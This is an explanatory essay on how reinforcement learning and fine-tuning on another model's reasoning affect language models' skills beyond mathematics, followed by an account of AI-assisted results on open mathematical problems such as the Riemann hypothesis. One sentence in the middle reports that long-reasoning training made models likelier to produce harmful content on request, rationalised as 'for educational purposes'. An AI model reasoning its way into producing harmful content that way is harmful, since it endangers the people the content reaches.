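Training the model to imitate long reasoning worked almost as well as reinforcement learning for mathematics and science, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at the last three tasks. Reinforcement learning raised every score, though instruction following barely improved.

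Some of these changes probably come from the form of the answers. Guessing whether statements are true would score about 50%, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the grading program usually couldn't find an answer in the model's output. The base model's 10.7% on planning, a multiple-choice test, is also suspiciously low, and all three kinds of training raised it by more than 50 points. The fall in instruction following from 69.2% to 42.3% is better evidence of real damage, because that test measures the form of the response.

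The researchers also measured how far training had moved each model from the base model. They recorded the models' internal activity on the same questions, reduced it to two numbers per layer, and calculated how far the average had shifted. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning, 19.2 after imitating long reasoning and 21.4 after imitating short solutions. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the figures were 36.9, 38.2 and 113.7. The reinforcement learning and long-reasoning models shifted by nearly the same amount on those tasks but had average scores of 53.2% and 21.1%, so the shift alone doesn't explain the damage.

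Their other measure, KL divergence, is larger when two models' probabilities for the next token differ more. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitating short solutions. In one example, the task was to write a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets. In the email from the model trained by reinforcement learning, only 14 tokens ranked differently in the base model's predictions. In the output of the model that had imitated long reasoning, 158 did, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which have little use in a resignation email. That output was probably longer, which would account for part of the difference.

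### Changes in core skills

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked for the skills behind these scores. They built a test of five:

- calculation, such as finding the second-largest prime factor of 49,766, which is 149
- enumeration, or listing every case that meets some conditions
- simulation, or following a process step by step
- fact retrieval, such as recalling the theorem that a problem needs
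- diagnosis, or finding an error that someone has put into a solution.

The models' results were fairly even across the five skills after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but uneven after supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model became about three times as good at diagnosis as its base version but got worse at enumeration and simulation. The 14-billion-parameter model fell below its base version in calculation, simulation and fact retrieval. Imitating long reasoning gave more even results than imitating short solutions, in physics as well as mathematics.

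Both methods changed about 98% of the parameters, and the average size of the change was almost the same. The difference in behaviour must therefore come from which changes the training made rather than how many it made.

This study used the same 14-billion-parameter models that Huan and colleagues had trained, and its smaller models were trained with the same recipe, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds detail about that experiment but doesn't show whether other fine-tuning would have the same effects.

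### Why the source of the text may matter

In that experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning learned from rewards instead of examples, and it was also the only one to train on its own text. The 2025 version of the study credited reinforcement learning for the transfer. The published version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* instead credits on-policy training, in which a model trains on its own text, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) supports this explanation, since its supervised method using on-policy data did better than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

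This example, with made-up numbers, shows how training on another model's text can move a model away from its habits. Suppose a model begins 60% of its solutions with "Let", 39% with "First" and 1% with "Hmm". Solutions that begin with "First" are right 80% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. Among the model's correct solutions, about 51% begin with "First", 49% with "Let" and under 1% with "Hmm". Training on these solutions shifts the model only slightly toward its better habit, with a KL divergence of 0.03 between the old and new shares.

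Suppose instead that the model imitates a teacher that begins 90% of its solutions with "Hmm" and splits the rest evenly between the other two words. The loss is lowest when the model does the same, even if "Hmm" has nothing to do with getting the answer right. The divergence is now 3.8, more than 100 times as large as before. The parameters that produce the first word of a solution also produce the first word of an email, so the change can spread to tasks outside the training data.

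On-policy training doesn't always keep a model's behavior close to what it was before training. Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, so changes can add up. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over 10,400 steps, whereas Huan and colleagues trained for only 140 steps.

The text's unfamiliarity also can't fully explain the damage. According to *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the student model's decline correlated only weakly with how improbable the teacher's text was to it. Training on lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher did much less harm than training on its ordinary chat responses, even though the numbers were less predictable to the student. Perhaps the harm comes from learning a different way of responding, which a list of numbers doesn't teach.

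Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge this more directly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 long solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues, who had stopped after one and a half passes. But after eight passes, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions. Several scores fell early in training before recovering. Responses were longest around the same time, when the model often kept exploring approaches that led nowhere.

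So a model can learn general skills from another model's text if it trains on good solutions for long enough. The result also depends heavily on the quality of the solutions, and training on a poorer set lowered the programming score to 20.4%. Long reasoning also made the models more likely to produce harmful content on request, sometimes after reasoning that it was "for educational purposes".

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared many models trained by reinforcement learning with their base versions, and also trained models on one subject at a time. Gains were large on tasks similar to the training problems but inconsistent elsewhere, and could vanish on tasks that need a different pattern of reasoning. Good mathematics scores therefore can't replace testing on other tasks, whichever training method produced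 the scores.

### From puzzles and games to mathematics

Transfer from other kinds of problem to mathematics can show which parts of mathematical skill aren't specific to mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle, including one where the player joins islands with the right number of bridges. They first fine-tuned the model on correct puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then used reinforcement learning on more puzzles. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

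The model attempted each of 100 hard olympiad problems 32 times. The share it solved at least once rose from 16% to 23% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model raised the share to 29%, or to 36% when a modified form was used instead.

The researchers trained a small classifier to sort the passages in each solution into nine types, such as calculating, checking and backtracking. Before training, the model's solutions to the olympiad problems contained almost no checking, tentative assumptions or backtracking. After fine-tuning on puzzles, the average solution had four checks and two tentative assumptions. Reinforcement learning then made unbroken runs of calculating and checking about twice as long, but cut tentative assumptions by 70% and backtracking by 80%. A model that usually finds the right approach to a puzzle gets little reward for considering other approaches,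 though it may need them on a harder problem.

The modified training gave an extra reward to correct solutions that the fine-tuned model would have been unlikely to write. This largely restored the lost habits, which were especially common in the solutions to problems that only the model trained this way solved.

The gain of 20 points is substantial, but the test has only 100 problems, and the model with the modified training solved just seven more of them than the model with ordinary reinforcement learning. On 123 problems from the Harvard-MIT tournament, it solved just four more than the model trained with fine-tuning alone. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that their model gained new abilities, unlike the models that Yue and colleagues tested. But 32 attempts are too few to settle this, since some of Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained ones only after hundreds of attempts.

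The model had also already trained on mathematics during Olmo 3's mid-training and instruction tuning, which is partly why the researchers chose it. They interpret the gain as the model getting better at searching and checking with knowledge it already had. These habits may themselves come partly from mathematics, because the DeepSeek model that supplied the puzzle solutions had probably learned to reason partly on mathematics problems.

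Ren and colleagues found a similar effect with Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues had used. Training Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate long solutions to the game raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training it on real mathematics problems raised the score to 17.0% when the solutions were short and to 66.0% when the same problems came with long reasoning. The searching and checking in the long solutions apparently mattered more than the subject, but using mathematics problems also helped.

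Training on the same Countdown solutions barely improved the mathematics of a weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B, whose AIME score rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. Training on long solutions to real mathematics problems raised the score to 16.7%. A model can learn habits of searching and checking from a game, but they seem to help only if it already knows enough mathematics to apply them.

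## Research problems solved with AI

An open problem is a strong test of transfer because a model can't copy the answer from its training data, unless someone published a solution that other mathematicians overlooked. The training data may even mislead the model, if most experts who wrote about the problem expected the wrong answer. In October and November 2026, AI systems solved open problems in algorithms and number theory, with human help that ranged from a single prompt to months of work by an expert.

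### Faster multiplication and Fourier transforms

The school method for multiplying two numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take n² small multiplications. People believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960, as Murtagh recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (2026). To multiply 12 by 34, the student's method needs three small multiplications instead of four: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. The first gives the number of hundreds, the second gives the number of ones, and the number of tens is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, so the product is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

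Later methods use the fast Fourier transform. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, illustrates this with 1234 × 5678. Grouped by place, the digit products add up to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these sums into 7,006,652. Calculating the sums directly takes 16 multiplications. The transform converts the digits of each number into a new list. Multiplying the two lists position by position and then reversing the transform gives the same sums. This method is much faster for long numbers. Until 2026, the best known method took about n log n steps for numbers with n binary digits.

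In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit integers in about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is a small positive constant. The mathematician David Harvey, who had helped to find the earlier n log n method, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that experts widely believed n log n was the best possible. He adds that most of the other results in the release were at least expected to be true, but this one wasn't. He judged the new bound plausible, though he hadn't checked most of the details.

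The algorithm has no practical use. If ε were, say, 0.01, it would save a factor of 20^0.01, or about 1.03, on million-bit numbers, and any extra work in each step would easily outweigh that saving. Vitalik finds that most recent AI-generated algorithms are likewise faster only at sizes nobody will ever use.

The October release also included a slightly faster Fourier transform, an improvement that Cook (2026) calls very theoretical in *Faster Fourier Transform*. On 24 November, OpenAI settled how few operations the transform needs in linear circuits, a standard model in which each operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the minimum for N samples is about N√(log N) operations, give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, log N is about 20, so its square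 root is about 4.5.

The result includes both a faster algorithm and a proof that no circuit of this kind can do much better. OpenAI released the proof in Lean, and someone outside the company rebuilt and rechecked it.

On the same day, OpenAI contradicted expert opinion in the other direction. Many researchers had expected that two n-by-n matrices could be multiplied in little more than n² operations, about as many as it takes to write down the entries. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's answer is about n^(9/4), and that Lean has checked part of the proof. A model that always favoured the more impressive answer would have missed this result, which is less convenient than experts had hoped.

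OpenAI said that most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of its expected value.

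According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model proved in October that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is an error of about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 if the full hypothesis is true. The mathematician Terence Tao called the result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI might together prove the full hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

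Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had worked on with Claude. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge used an internal model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

In the statement he released with it, Alpöge says the argument derives from one by Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's idea was to use repeated zeros to get a tighter limit on the number of points in a set. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it is zero at every point in a set, the set has at most 100 points. If each of these zeros is repeated five times, the set has at most 20.

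This is hard to copy for whole numbers. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge started with a simpler setting where he could combine two quite different ideas, then guided the work to a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested getting the effect of repetition from a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has √X lifts (1,000 if X is a million), and each lift has the effect of one repetition.

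Alpöge says this was one of tens of suggestions by Claude that astonished him. He also writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has little mastery of the advanced theory it used there. Another idea may have come from OpenAI's model, because he recognised an argument in its results as Stepanov's method without the repetition. His timeline begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's big release.

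This account of who supplied which idea comes from Alpöge, one of the two parties, and from Claude, his employer's model, which compiled the timeline. Alpöge warns that he was partly paraphrasing Claude's summary of mathematics he doesn't yet know well. Still, he had no obvious reason to play down his own part. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report describing months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, very unlike OpenAI's single prompts.

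*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption.

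Ordinary mathematical writing is much harder to check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

Most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of check. But people don't yet understand the argument well. Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet fully prove any of them.

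### How often the systems succeed

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a system fails. When OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems in August 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A few sources do give results for a whole list of problems:

| Date in 2026 | Problems attempted | Solved | Rate |
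|---|---|---|---|
| February | 10 First Proof problems (OpenAI's internal model) | perhaps 5 | 50% |
| May | 353 Erdős problems (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 9 | 2.5% |
| May | 492 conjectures about number sequences (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 44 | 8.9% |
| October | about 4,000 open problems (OpenAI's internal model) | 372, some only in part | 9.3% |
| October | 10 new First Proof problems (best system) | 9 | 90% |

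The First Proof problems weren't strictly open, because their authors had found answers but not published them. This may be why the rates are so much higher. The February result is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. The rules didn't allow human help, but according to The Stack, OpenAI's researchers prompted the model along the way without keeping clear records.

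Tsoukalas and colleagues give the firmest figures, because Lean checked every proof they counted. Their rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's from October, since the problem lists differ in difficulty and OpenAI's count includes partial solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered about 234 of its 372 problems (63%) fully solved. That is roughly 6% of the problems its model attempted, far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, possibly because the earlier problems were easier.

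Counting failed attempts raises the average ChatGPT Pro thinking time for each of the 372 results from three hours to about 32, if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

Even a 6% success rate is remarkable on problems mathematicians had left unsolved, and it is useful as long as someone can tell which proofs are right. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, about 5% of the total, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. More errors may have emerged later, but experts evidently didn't find fatal flaws in most of the model's proofs when they first read them.

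### Where the ability came from

These results show that language models can produce answers that people have not already written. Harvey concludes that an automated system now solves hard problems far better than any human, though he limits this claim to the problem-solving part of research.

The methods, by contrast, came largely from human mathematics. Alpöge's proof builds on Stepanov's argument, and an expert Torres cites thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. OpenAI's paper on the 7/8 result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Combining known methods still takes skill, which the small model in Sun and colleagues' experiments mostly failed to learn from short training runs. The models behind the new results could do it, but it isn't clear which part of their training gave them this ability.

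To find out how much pretraining and post-training each contributed to these results, researchers would have to give the same problems to a base model and each of its post-trained versions, with the same computing power and the same checks. None of the companies' accounts of the results includes such a comparison. Pretraining probably supplied most of the models' knowledge, and reinforcement learning may have taught them to search longer and notice their mistakes, but the results would look much the same if the two stages had contributed in quite different proportions.

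The amount of computing power also varied enormously. TechSpot reports that in September OpenAI spent millions of dollars solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Leech and colleagues put the number of agents at 10,000. They note that most of the October results used too little computing for anything similar. Running many attempts in parallel therefore can't explain all the successes, though it may have been essential for the hardest ones.

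Human direction is just as hard to separate from the models' own ability. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and it is unclear how far Claude would have got without it. Even a single prompt can contain a valuable hint. For example, asking for a multiplication algorithm faster than n log n would lead the model to ignore expert opinion, while with a neutral question it would have to discover that the experts were wrong. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its results, so outsiders can't check most of them for such hints.

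A smaller result from August suggests that expert opinion can still influence a post-trained model. While working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits the model with the argument and Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the work. Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of the finding at first. This was reasonable, because *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. A model trained on mathematicians' writing would learn to expect its own work to be wrong too, which in this case was a mistake.
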